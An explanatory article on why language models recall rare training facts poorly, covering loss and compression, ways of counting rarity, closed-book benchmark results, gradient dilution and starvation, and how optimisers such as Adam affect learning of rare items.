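# Why language models reproduce rare training content poorly: training signal, storage limits and recall

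## How a language model learns from text, and what counts as rare

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, mostly from the web, and it answers questions by continuing them. Such models do well on topics that many web pages discuss and badly on topics that few pages mention. Their bad answers are often fluent but false. One explanation treats the trained model as a compressed copy of its training text that loses rare content first, because that content had so little influence on training. To judge this explanation, a reader needs to know roughly how training works and what researchers count when they call a fact rare.

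### Prediction, loss and the gradient

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or parts of words; in English a token averages about three quarters of a word. For the training sentence "Dante was born in Florence", the model receives the correct preceding tokens at each position and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "Dante was born in", it might give "Florence" a probability of 1/64 and "Rome" 1/8. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines the error at each position, called the cross-entropy loss, as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. With base-2 logarithms, the loss for "Florence" is 6 at a probability of 1/64, 1 at a probability of 1/2, and 0 at a probability of 1.

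The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Training uses the gradient to shift every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. An example's training signal is its influence on these shifts. At the model's output, the signal on the correct token's score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave that token and the loss uses natural logarithms. At p = 1/64 the signal is close to its maximum of 1, while at p = 0.99 it is only 0.01. A surprising sentence therefore changes the weights much more than one the model already predicts well, whether or not the surprising sentence is rare.

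The weights change once per training step, not after every sentence. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) divides a step into four phases. A forward pass computes the predictions, a backward pass computes the gradient, the system adds up gradients from many stretches of text, and a single update then changes the weights. The text used for one update is called a batch and typically contains between one and ten million tokens. In the paper's comparison, the whole *Divine Comedy*, at roughly 125,000 tokens, would fill about 3.9 per cent of one batch for GPT-3, the model OpenAI described in 2020. The loss for a batch is an average over its tokens, so "Florence" in the example sentence would supply one of the 3.2 million terms in a GPT-3 batch.

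A fact gets one exposure each time the model trains on an example that states it. If only one document in the corpus gives Dante's birthplace, and training runs through the corpus once, the fact has one exposure and directly affects the finished model only through a single term in a single update.

### Why prediction is compression, and where the loss comes in

The same logarithm measures the length of a code. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains the connection using arithmetic coding, a standard method for turning probabilities into bits. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it into one piece for each possible symbol, with widths proportional to the model's probabilities. It keeps the piece for the symbol that occurs, then divides that piece in the same way for the next symbol. In the paper's example, the letter A has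 probability 0.45, so the interval shrinks to 0–0.45. The letter I follows with probability 0.6, and the interval shrinks to 0.09–0.36. Any number inside the last interval identifies the whole text. The interval's width is the product of all the probabilities, and naming a number inside an interval of width w takes about −log₂ w bits. A token with probability p therefore adds −log₂ p bits, which is its loss, so training that lowers the average loss also shortens the code.

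So far this is lossless compression, since a decoder with the same model can recover every letter from the code. Delétang and colleagues found that Llama 2, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta, compressed the first billion bytes of English Wikipedia to 8.9 per cent of their original size, not counting the model's own size. The common program gzip reached 32.3 per cent. If the weights are counted as part of the compressed file, the figure for Llama 2 rises to 1,408.9 per cent, because the weights alone take up fourteen times as much space as the text.

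*Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes training as the construction of a two-part code. The first part is the weights, and the second is the bits needed to correct the model's predictions. The corpus can be rebuilt exactly from both parts together, but a developer ships only the weights. The weights alone are a lossy record, so only part of the data can be recovered from them.

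According to Conklin's *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, an essay for general readers, the training text for a large model runs to tens of terabytes. If web text compressed as well as Wikipedia does under Llama 2, ten terabytes would still need 890 gigabytes, while a model of 100 billion parameters at two bytes each occupies 200 gigabytes. This rough calculation shows that the model must lose much of its training text, but it doesn't show which parts.

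The popular image of this process comes from the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, who called ChatGPT a blurry JPEG of the web in a February 2023 *New Yorker* essay. A JPEG file saves space by discarding fine variations of colour that the eye hardly registers, so it only approximates the original photograph. The comparison is apt in that language models also discard detail, but it is less helpful on rarity. JPEG applies the same rules to every picture, so a photograph of an obscure village comes out no blurrier than one of the Eiffel Tower. Engineers also chose what JPEG discards, whereas what a language model discards results from its training objective. Conklin's essay has a table of what MP3, JPEG and language models each forget, with a question mark in the entry for language models.

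Some direct evidence indicates that training discards information selectively. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, measured how much a model's internal representations of a passage reveal about the text already read and about the text to come. During the training of OLMo2 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, both quantities rose at first. Later, the representations lost information about the preceding text that did not help with prediction. This supports the view of training as lossy compression, but it bears only indirectly on rare facts. The measurement uses single tokens and runs of at most four, averaged over a sample of web text, so it would not show whether the model had retained a particular person's birthplace.

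### The long tail and four ways to count it

Word frequencies fall off steeply in any large body of text. Under Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common word occurs about a tenth as often as the most common. In a language with a million distinct words that followed the law exactly, the hundred most common words would make up 36 per cent of running text. The 900,000 rarest would each occur less than once in 1.4 million words, but together they would make up 16 per cent of the text. According to Heaps' law, the number of distinct words keeps growing as a text gets longer, though ever more slowly. A bigger corpus therefore contains more examples of the rare words found in a smaller one, and also adds new rare words.

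Facts appear to follow a similar pattern. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a small fraction of facts that occur very often and a majority, the long tail, that occur rarely. The survey also includes in the long tail events that happened after a model's training data ends. The model had no exposure to these events, so weak learning isn't needed to explain why it gets them wrong.

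What counts as rare depends on the unit being counted, and studies use different units. The easiest thing to count is how often a corpus mentions an entity (a named person, place or thing). *RPDR* (2026) describes a system that uses retrieved documents to answer long-tail questions, which it defines as those whose subject's frequency is at or below a chosen threshold. This measure can miss rare facts about frequently mentioned entities. Many documents mention Dante, for example, but a fact about his creditors might appear in only one.

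Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, came closer to counting exposures. They ran software that recognises entities over 2.1 terabytes of training text, which took about three weeks on 128 processor cores. For each quiz question, they then counted the documents containing both the entity in the question and the entity in the answer. For a question about Dante's birthplace, they counted documents with both "Dante" and "Florence". These joint counts were most useful for rare pairs, because when the two entities occurred together fewer than five times, counts of either one alone no longer tracked the models' accuracy.

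Even so, a document can mention Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. Kandpal and colleagues drew 300 questions and read one matching document for each. A third of the documents held enough information to answer the question, another 27 per cent held something relevant, and the rest were of no use. If that rate applied to all facts, a count of ten would include only three or four documents that could teach the model the fact, though the sample does not establish the rate for the rarest facts. Any estimate of how many documents a model needs to learn a fact is inflated in the same way if it uses these counts.

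Other studies work with rare words. *LongTail-Swap* (2025), a benchmark for models trained on small corpora, tests whether a model handles the meaning and grammar of words that seldom appeared in its training data. A program can count words exactly, but these counts are a poor guide to how rare a fact is, because a rare fact may consist entirely of common words. Badhe and colleagues point out that the software that splits text into tokens tends to break rare names into many fragments, so the model has to learn a long sequence where a common name would be a single token.

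Companies often keep their training data secret, so outside researchers can't count how often something appears in it. Instead, they use proxies such as Wikipedia page views or the number of citations to a scholar's work. These measure readers' interest, which usually but not always matches how much has been written. Some studies also rank entities only against others of the same kind. *Head-to-Tail* (2023) sorts the entities in each domain by popularity into head, torso and tail groups. Even for academics in the head group, GPT-4 answered only 16 per cent of questions correctly. A scholar who is famous in the profession may still be obscure on the web, so a head entity in one domain may be much rarer in web text than a head entity in another.

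A better substitute is to count in another corpus that is open. Kandpal and colleagues did this for GPT-3 by scaling up counts from a public collection of web pages. The method has some support, because facts that are rare in one large collection of English text are mostly rare in others. When the researchers compared five open corpora, the ranking of questions by number of relevant documents was nearly the same in all of them, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97.

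### Three things called memorisation

The word "memorisation" has at least three meanings in this literature, and some apparent disagreements come from mixing them.

Verbatim memorisation is the ability to reproduce a training text word for word. A tester usually supplies the opening of a passage and checks whether the model continues it exactly. Factual memorisation is the ability to reproduce a fact, such as Dante's birth in Florence, however the question is worded and whichever documents the fact came from. A model may have either ability without the other; for example, it may recite a software licence but fail a simple question about its terms.

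Counterfactual memorisation is a comparison between models. Train many models on random selections from a corpus, and take their average performance on an example x in two groups, those whose selection included x and those whose selection did not. The difference is the counterfactual memorisation of x:

mem(x) = average performance on x when training included x − average performance on x when training left x out

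Including any one page about Dante's birthplace in the training data makes almost no difference, since thousands of other pages supply the same fact. Including the only page that records when a village was founded can make a large difference. A text that recurs a thousand times is a good candidate for verbatim memorisation, but no single copy has much counterfactual effect because the other copies remain. Reports that models memorise frequent text and reports that they memorise rare text may therefore both be right, if they measure memorisation differently.

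### The argument and its rivals

The explanation under examination has four steps.

1. A fact in the long tail has few exposures.
2. Each update averages the gradient over millions of tokens, so across the whole of training the fact contributes a share of the total push on the weights roughly proportional to its frequency.
3. The weights therefore encode the fact weakly, and updates from other examples that use the same weights may undo even that much (an effect known as interference).
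4. When someone asks about the fact, the model gives the true answer too little probability and produces a more common continuation in its place, a fabrication.

Badhe and colleagues describe the core of this argument as "gradient dilution", in which the expected update from a fact is proportional to its frequency, and updates from the dominant data frequently overwrite the sparse, erratic updates from rare facts. Step 1 is true by definition. Step 2 would be simple arithmetic if every token produced an equally large gradient, but the factor 1 − p shrinks the gradients of common facts once the model predicts them well, so the share from rare facts grows. The argument depends mainly on the inference from step 2 to step 3, which is uncertain because a small update that nothing opposes might still have a lasting effect.

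There are three rival views. The first is that the weights run out of capacity, so a stronger signal for some rare facts would only displace others. The second, which contradicts step 3, is that the weights often do contain the rare fact but the question fails to elicit it. The third is that the long tail is so large that a model must memorise rare examples to predict well, so successful training should preserve many of the things that would be lost according to the compression argument.

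## How accuracy falls as facts become rarer

Most evidence on rare facts comes from closed-book tests, in which a model answers short factual questions without documents or a search engine. Researchers group the questions by how common the facts are and compare accuracy across the groups. Accuracy falls with rarity in nearly every such test, but by how much depends on the model and on what the researchers counted to measure rarity.

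### Accuracy against document counts

Kandpal and colleagues made the standard measurement by comparing models' accuracy on each question with the number of training documents that mention both the question and answer entities. They took their questions from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, and Natural Questions, a collection of queries people typed into Google. They dropped any question for which no document mentioned both entities. Each prompt contained four solved examples before the test question, and an answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched an accepted one.

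BLOOM-176B, an open multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25 per cent of TriviaQA questions with about ten relevant training documents, and more than 55 per cent of those with about 10,000. On average, each tenfold increase in relevant documents added about ten percentage points. At that rate, a corpus five times as large with the same mix of topics would add only about seven points, which fits the researchers' view that more data of the same kind would help little. The GPT-Neo family, with 125 million to 20 billion parameters, showed the same trend, as did both families on Natural Questions. Accuracy also rose with model size. On TriviaQA questions with over 100,000 relevant documents, BLOOM-176B was more than four times as accurate as the smallest BLOOM model, which has 560 million parameters.

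Kandpal and colleagues used human answers to Natural Questions to check whether this correlation arises because questions about obscure things are harder. Five people had answered each question with the necessary background text in front of them, and the researchers scored each person against the other four. Human accuracy was highest on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. The researchers suggest this is because questions about rare entities tend to be simpler and the Wikipedia pages about them are shorter.

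Because these people could read the answer, the comparison shows only that rare questions are no harder to understand or to answer from a text. People working from memory would presumably also do worse on obscure facts. GPT-Neo models behaved like the human readers when given a 300-word Wikipedia passage containing the answer. Their accuracy rose steeply, most of all on rare facts, and rare questions became easier than common ones, reversing the usual trend. So the models could understand the rare questions but lacked either the fact itself or a way to recall it.

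### Retraining without the documents

To test whether the documents themselves cause the difference, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of English web text. They then sampled 100 TriviaQA questions from each band of document counts (one to ten, ten to a hundred, and so on), deleted every relevant document for those questions (about 30 per cent of C4), and trained a second model on the rest. Each model trained on its data once, so the second also had 30 per cent fewer training steps, which made it slightly worse overall. The researchers therefore compared the two only on questions whose documents they had deleted.

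The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents, which is good evidence that models learn common facts from such documents. On questions that had few, the two models differed little because the first already got most of them wrong. A handful of documents had taught a model of this size almost nothing that the quiz could detect. The experiment can't show whether those documents left no trace in the weights or a trace too faint to change the answer.

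The study's main weakness is its document count, since only about 60 per cent of the counted documents were relevant and only a third contained the answer to the question. This overcounting matters most for the rarest facts. If each counted document had an independent one-in-three chance of stating the answer, the answer would be missing from the counted documents for two thirds of the questions with one such document and 13 per cent of those with five. Some failures in the rarest groups may therefore concern facts that were absent from the training data. The counts also miss documents that state a fact without naming both entities in a form the software recognises, so they can be too low as well.

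### Larger models and retrieved text

Kandpal and colleagues also asked how large a model would have to be to answer rare questions well. They took Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents and plotted BLOOM's accuracy against the logarithm of its size. A straight line fitted the points closely (R² = 0.98). They extended the line to estimate how many parameters the model would need to reach competitive accuracy. They give the estimate as one quadrillion (10¹⁵) in the paper's introduction, but as more than 10¹⁸ in its section on scaling.

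Both estimates extrapolate far beyond the data. The BLOOM models span a factor of about 300 in size, and even the smaller estimate is about 5,700 times the size of the largest model. The target was also demanding: to match either people who had the source text open or a strong system trained for the task. The extrapolation also assumes that only model size changes, but developers have since changed their training data and methods too.

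Retrieval was more promising. The researchers gave GPT-Neo models the three Wikipedia paragraphs that best matched each question according to BM25, a standard keyword-based ranking method. Accuracy improved at every level of document count, and most for rare facts. BM25 found the right paragraph somewhat less often for rare facts, so accuracy still depended mildly on frequency.

### Popularity in place of counts

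Two other early studies measured popularity instead of counting documents. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) built PopQA, 14,000 questions about 16 types of relation, such as a book's author or a person's occupation. They drew the facts at random from Wikidata, a public database, and ranked the subjects of the questions by monthly Wikipedia page views. Nearly all the improvement from larger models was on questions about popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, GPT-Neo models with 6 and 20 billion parameters scored 15 and 16 per cent, and GPT-3 scored 19 per cent, compared with its 35 per cent on the whole set.

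Even those low scores on rare facts probably include some correct guesses. Models can often guess a person's country from the name, and their accuracy on country questions was high and showed no trend with popularity. On colour questions, they tended to give the most common answer, red. Where guessing was difficult, as with authors and film directors, the larger models' accuracy followed popularity closely.

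Mallen and colleagues concluded that increasing model size does little to improve accuracy on rare facts, whereas Kandpal and colleagues found that it steadily improves accuracy on rare questions, but far too little to solve the problem. They may disagree partly because they mean different things by "rare". PopQA probably includes rarer subjects because it draws them at random from a database, and quiz writers and search users rarely ask about such subjects. Later work combines model size and topic frequency in one formula. Retrieval also helped a smaller model outperform a larger one on PopQA's rare subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion parameters and one retrieved paragraph beat GPT-3 without retrieval. On popular subjects, however, a misleading paragraph could make a large model's answers worse.

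*Head-to-Tail*, a benchmark of about 18,000 questions from researchers at Meta, ranks entities by popularity and divides them into head, torso and tail groups, each accounting for a third of total popularity. This puts more than 99.9 per cent of films in the tail. GPT-4 correctly answered 40 per cent of head questions, 33 per cent of torso questions and 19 per cent of tail questions. The drop from torso to tail was much sharper for films alone, where it scored 59 per cent in the head, 55 in the torso and 11 in the tail. For books, it did slightly better on the torso than on the head.

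The prompt in this benchmark allowed models to answer "unsure", and they used the option differently. GPT-4 gave fewer wrong answers on the tail than on the head (16 against 23 per cent) because it declined more often. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave more wrong answers on the tail (39 against 30 per cent). Whether the open-domain questions asked about widely recorded attributes or obscure ones made no consistent difference to performance. GPT-4 did better on the common attributes, while ChatGPT did better on the rare ones.

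### Rare words in small models

Researchers can measure a model's exposure far more exactly when they study words and small training corpora. *LongTail-Swap* tests 16 models of roughly 125 to 150 million parameters, half of them trained on 10 million words and half on 100 million. Some items swap a word between two sentences, which produces nonsense such as a cat sailing on the sea. A model passes an item if it gives the original sentence a higher probability than the altered one, so guessing scores 50 per cent. Other items swap two forms of the same word ("sleep" and "sleeping") or break grammatical agreement.

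Average accuracy fell by 21 percentage points from the most frequent words to the rarest in the models trained on 10 million words, and by 16 points in those trained on 100 million. Accuracy on word meaning fell most, by 32 and 29 points respectively. Accuracy on agreement fell least, and in the models trained on 100 million words its link with frequency was no longer statistically reliable. The researchers suggest that if the tokeniser splits off a plural "-s", a model can check agreement without having learned the noun.

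The small models still scored clearly above chance on words that had occurred only once in training. They may have learned something about the word from a single update, or worked out its meaning from familiar fragments. Before accepting an item on word meaning, the researchers showed a much larger model one training sentence with the rare word replaced with "blick", and kept the item only if that model could then tell which new sentence used "blick" properly. The single sentence therefore contained enough information for the larger model to answer correctly, but the small models often failed to retain it.

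Models trained on 100 million words knew a rare word better than models trained on 10 million when it occurred the same number of times in both corpora, even though it made up a tenth as much of the larger corpus. Dilution alone therefore does not determine what a model learns. The researchers attribute the result to the larger corpus teaching more about the surrounding words, which makes each occurrence of the rare word more informative. The number of exposures and the model's existing knowledge both seem to matter, and a fact's share of the corpus does not fully reflect either.

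Model design also mattered, as some designs evidently learned more than others from the same few exposures. Among models trained on 100 million words, the gap between the best and worst scores on word meaning was 3.8 times as wide for the rarest words as for the most frequent.

### What recent models recall

Models have improved greatly since the first of these studies. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on ElephantBench, a set of 1,094 questions to which reliable sources give different answers. For example, one source gives Mother Teresa's birth date as 26 August 1910, and another gives 27 August. The researchers found these conflicts in web pages that a standard quality filter would remove from training data. A response counts as complete recall if it gives every documented answer and nothing false, as partial recall if it gives only some, and as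 a failure if it gives none or includes an error.

Complete recall averaged 5.48 per cent for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The best result, 52.38 per cent, came from Kimi-K3, an open-weight Chinese model with more than a trillion parameters. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, the errors changed as the models grew.

| Model | Complete recall (%) | Partial recall (%) | Failure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
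| Qwen3.5, 2 billion parameters | 1.65 | 17.00 | 81.35 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 12.25 | 46.25 | 41.50 |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion | 21.02 | 55.94 | 23.03 |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion | 32.27 | 59.23 | 8.50 |
| Kimi-K3, over 1 trillion | 52.38 | 45.25 | 2.38 |

When a question has two documented answers, small models mostly give neither, whereas the largest nearly always give at least one but often omit the other. Frequency helps to predict which one they omit. The researchers counted the pages supporting each answer in an open web corpus, as a stand-in for the models' undisclosed training data. When the less common answer had one standard deviation more pages, the rate of giving both answers was 15 points higher. More pages for the more common answer were mainly associated with fewer responses that gave neither answer and more that gave only one.

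These facts may be less rare than the paper's term "long tail" suggests. A page about a familiar subject can fail a quality filter, and the researchers kept a question only if they could find independent, authoritative support for each answer, for instance in Wikipedia. A model that recalls only some of the answers can also still have the others in its weights. In two cases the researchers examined, a model gave both dates or figures without step-by-step reasoning, but settled on one as the consensus when it reasoned. Reasoning had the opposite effect in several large models. It raised complete recall by 14 points in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, although it adds nothing to the weights.

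The models also failed on different questions. Choosing the best response from all 32 for each question would raise complete recall to 81 per cent and give every question at least one documented answer. If frequency alone determined what a model could recall, the models' failures should overlap more, although some of the variation is probably chance, and the models did not all train on the same text.

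### Current closed-book scores

Older question sets no longer separate the best models. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) describes TriviaQA and Natural Questions as saturated and introduces SimpleQA, OpenAI's harder set of 4,326 questions. GPT-4o scored below 50 per cent on it. Google researchers later corrected the set and cut it to 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified* (2025). Google DeepMind (2025) reported that accuracy on this version rose from 54.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1 per cent for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

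These scores partly reflect how willing a model is to guess. According to the *SimpleQA Verified* page of Epoch AI, a research group, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82 per cent of the questions when given no further instructions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2 per cent. In August 2026, Epoch AI began telling models that a wrong guess carries no penalty. Refusals among the models it retested fell from an average of 15 per cent to under 1 per cent, and the group withdrew its earlier scores.

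*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) measures knowledge separately from willingness to guess, using 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to answer a difficult question wrongly than correctly. The firm has since removed questions that had become too easy, and its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page lists Claude Fable 5.2 in first place on the revised set, with 79 per cent correct. The model's net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, is 67, so it answered about 12 per cent of the questions wrongly and declined or only partly answered the other 9 per cent.

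Specialist knowledge still lags behind reasoning in some of the strongest models. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported results on HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 expert-level questions, half testing specialist knowledge and half testing reasoning. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78 per cent on the reasoning half, but 58 and 50 per cent respectively on the knowledge half. The halves may differ in difficulty, so the gap is only suggestive.

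These scores don't show how accuracy varies with a fact's frequency, because the benchmarks don't report how often each fact occurs in training data. The questions were also chosen partly because earlier models got them wrong, which favours confusing facts as well as rare ones. One part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) accepts only questions whose answers are in Wikipedia, so models had probably seen the answers in training. Gemini 3 Pro made 35 per cent fewer errors there than Gemini 2.5 Pro but still made some, so exposure to a fact evidently doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

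### Why the fall fits every view

The dilution argument predicts that accuracy will fall as facts become rarer, but a shortage of capacity would produce the same curve. A model with limited room reduces its average loss most by storing the most frequent facts, so it would lose the rare ones first. If the problem is recall, frequent facts have an advantage because they appear in many different wordings, any of which may resemble the question. A fact stated once may be stored in the weights, but the question may fail to retrieve it. The view that good models must memorise rare examples is also compatible with a fall in accuracy, since it requires them to memorise many such examples but not all, and models do answer some rare questions correctly.

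The other results are nearly as ambiguous. A larger model has more storage capacity, but it may also learn more from each exposure, lose less to interference and recall what it has stored more easily. Removing a fact's documents should lower accuracy under any of these explanations, and a retrieved paragraph should help whether the model lacks the fact or has stored it but can't recall it. The gain from reasoning on ElephantBench fits the recall explanation best, though reasoning may also just make a model more willing to list a second answer. To separate the explanations, researchers have to control the number of exposures while varying the model's size or the competing material, or use a benchmark such as WikiProfile, which tests separately whether a model has encoded a fact and whether it can recall it.

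## The view that rare examples get too small a share of the gradient

The dilution argument rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose example i makes up a fraction p_i of the training data, and let ℓ_i(w) be the loss on that example when the model has weights w. Training lowers the average loss, which is a sum weighted by frequency:

L(w) = Σ p_i ℓ_i(w)

The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so the average push on the weights is

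∇L(w) = Σ p_i ∇ℓ_i(w)

Each example contributes its own gradient multiplied by its frequency.

If one in a billion training sequences contains a fact and each batch has 2,048 sequences, the fact appears about once in 488,000 steps and makes up 1/2,048 of the batch in that step. Multiplying the two fractions gives one billionth, which is p_i. A fact contained in 100,000 of the billion sequences appears about once in five steps.

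A higher learning rate would enlarge the update from the rare fact, but it would enlarge all the others too, and the most frequent examples limit how high the rate can go. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, illustrate this with a toy model in which each class k has one weight, w_k, and a loss of ½w_k². With a learning rate of α, each step of gradient descent multiplies w_k by (1 − αp_k), where p_k is the frequency of class k. Training becomes unstable if α goes far above 1/p_1, where class 1 is the most common. At α = 1/p_1, that class reaches its optimum in a single step, while a class a thousand times rarer needs about 700 steps to get halfway.

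Badhe and colleagues rank this effect, gradient dilution, among the main reasons models lose rare knowledge. They add that frequent concepts produce steady gradients that stabilise the weights.

### Gradient starvation is a different effect

Badhe and colleagues also call the result of dilution "gradient starvation", citing a paper that uses the term for something else. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018), where it describes competition between features of the same examples. In that paper's set-up, a network sorts examples into two classes. Every example in one class has feature A, some also have feature B, and neither feature occurs in the other class, so either is enough to identify the class. The network learns A faster. Once it classifies the examples correctly from A, their loss is close to zero, and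 so is the gradient that would have taught it B.

The effect can be large. Suppose a tenth of the class has feature B, and training stops when the network is 99 per cent confident about examples that have only A. Under the paper's assumptions, the network will be at most 61 per cent confident about an example that has only B, where 50 per cent is chance. The researchers also trained a network to tell cats from dogs after brightening all the dog photographs and darkening the cat photographs. It scored 100 per cent on test photographs altered in the same way and 43 per cent on the unaltered versions.

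*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020), which the survey cites, made the definition more general. One feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. The proof requires the two features to occur together in the same examples. If each feature belongs to a single example, the equations for the features are independent and no feature affects any other. A fact that appears in only one document, with nothing else in the sentence to predict it from, is close to this case, so rarity alone does not cause starvation.

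Gradient starvation in the original sense could still affect how models learn facts. If a person's surname already makes Italy a likely country of birth, a sentence that gives the country produces little gradient, so the model learns little about that person in particular. This could happen with famous people as well as obscure ones. Mallen and colleagues found that models can often guess a country from a name, which suggests that such shortcuts are common.

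### Surprise and weight of numbers

Surprise works against dilution, because a badly predicted example has a large gradient of its own. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon in Associative Memory Learning*, derived the full expression for a simplified model that stores facts as links between a query and an answer in one matrix of weights. The gradient is a sum of terms, each the product of three factors:

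frequency of the query × prediction error × link between query and answer

The prediction error on the right answer is one minus the probability the model gives it. Suppose one fact is 100,000 times as common as another. If the model gives the right answer for the common fact a probability of 0.999, the error is 0.001. The error on a rare fact that the model has not learned is close to 1. The common fact's average contribution to the gradient is then about 100 times as large as the rare one's, rather than 100,000 times.

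Rare items also matter more to the total loss than their individual frequencies suggest. Kunstner and colleagues compare language with a task that has two classes in a ratio of 99 to 1. In that task, a model can do badly on the smaller class and still do well on 99 per cent of the data. In text that follows Zipf's law, rare words together make up a large part of the data, so a model that does badly on all of them will have a high average loss.

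This pushes the model to learn rare words in general, but it helps less with any one rare fact. A million facts that each occur once in a billion sequences together make up a thousandth of the corpus, but their gradients mostly point in unrelated directions. Learning one of these facts therefore does little to help the model learn the next, unless they share a pattern.

### Why the choice of optimiser matters

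The calculations so far assume plain gradient descent, which changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. Developers of language models have long preferred Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradients. A weight whose gradients are always small therefore moves about as far as one whose gradients are always large.

Kunstner and colleagues found that this makes a great difference to rare words. They trained the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on Wikipedia articles and grouped the words by frequency, with each group covering about a tenth of the text. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual form of the plain method, made little or no progress on the least frequent words, while Adam lowered the loss in every group.

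The same effect appeared in an experiment with images, which shows that it does not depend on anything peculiar to language. The experiment added about 10,000 new classes of five images each to a standard set of handwritten digits, which has 10 classes of about 5,000 images each. The new images were copies of existing ones with a barcode in one corner. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare half of the data, while Adam learned both halves. Each update used the whole dataset, so gradient descent was slow to learn the rare classes because their contributions were small, not because they were missing from most batches.

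In further tests, Adam's advantage seemed to come mainly from the direction of its update. Sign descent, which changes every weight by the same amount and uses the gradient only to decide whether to raise or lower it, did about as well as Adam on rare classes. Rescaling the whole gradient to a fixed length helped less. Counting rare classes more heavily in the loss also improved plain gradient descent, as expected if the problem was their small share of the gradient.

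The researchers then proved the difference for a simple linear model. Word k makes up a fraction p_k of the data, and the input whose right answer is word k is a vector with a 1 in position k and zeros elsewhere, so each input uses its own weights. All weights start at zero, so by symmetry the wrong answers to a given input always have equal scores. The loss on word k then depends only on the gap between the right answer's score and the score shared by the wrong answers.

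- Under gradient descent with very small steps, the gap grows at a rate proportional to p_k(1 − q_k), where q_k is the model's current probability for the right word. Growth slows as q_k approaches 1, and after time t the loss is roughly proportional to 1/(p_k t). A word that is a thousand times rarer takes a thousand times as long to reach the same loss.
- Under sign descent, the size of the gradient has no effect. The gap grows at a constant speed, so the loss falls exponentially, at a rate that does not depend on p_k.

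The result for gradient descent, which Li and colleagues also obtained for stored facts, shows how rarity and surprise balance out. At a fixed batch size and learning rate, p_k t is proportional to the number of exposures so far, so the loss in these models depends on how many times an item has occurred. The item's share of the corpus matters only because it determines that number. This fits the *LongTail-Swap* finding that models learned a rare word no worse when the same number of occurrences made up a smaller share of a larger corpus.

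Once a model has learned an item well, its prediction error on that item is about equal to its loss, or about 1/(p_k t). The item's average contribution to the gradient is then about p_k × 1/(p_k t), or 1/t, whatever its frequency, because the larger error on rarer items fully offsets their rarity. But the prediction error can't exceed 1, so it can't offset the rarity of an item that the model has barely begun to learn. That item's contribution stays proportional to its frequency, and the dilution argument fully applies to it.

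*Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (Kunstner and Bach, 2025), a follow-up study, analyzes how the problem grows with vocabulary size in a model that predicts each word from the one before. When word frequencies follow Zipf's law, the number of steps gradient descent needs to reach a small error grows almost in proportion to vocabulary size. For sign descent, the number of steps grows with the square root of vocabulary size, so sign descent is about 100 times faster for typical vocabularies. Zipf's law is the worst case for gradient descent because the frequencies are very unequal, yet rare words still account for much of the loss. If frequencies fall off more steeply, a few common words account for most of the loss and sign descent loses its advantage.

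### From rare words to rare facts

These results mostly concern individual words. In a language model's last layer, each token has its own row of weights that sets its score, so Adam can enlarge the steps for a rare token's row without affecting the rest. Kunstner and Bach cite research that traces much of Adam's benefit to the first and last layers, where such token-specific weights are. However, a fact such as a village's founding date may consist entirely of common tokens, and the model stores the link between them in weights that many other facts also use.

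Kunstner and colleagues acknowledge that their proof favours sign descent because each input in it has its own weights. Li and colleagues examined what happens when inputs share weights. If a common fact contributes +0.1 to the gradient of a weight and a rare fact contributes −0.0001, the sum is positive, so sign descent moves the weight exactly as it would without the rare fact. Plain gradient descent would keep the rare fact's small contribution. In simulations with 100 facts of ten frequencies, sign descent failed to learn the rare ones properly, and AdamW, a common variant of Adam, learned the facts unevenly and with large swings in its loss.

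In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result for a single update. They represented each fact's query and answer as vectors. If the vectors for different facts use separate coordinates, a simplified Adam learns common and rare facts equally well. If the vectors overlap, the model can be almost certain of the best-learned fact while its probability for the worst-learned one shrinks towards zero as the number of facts grows.

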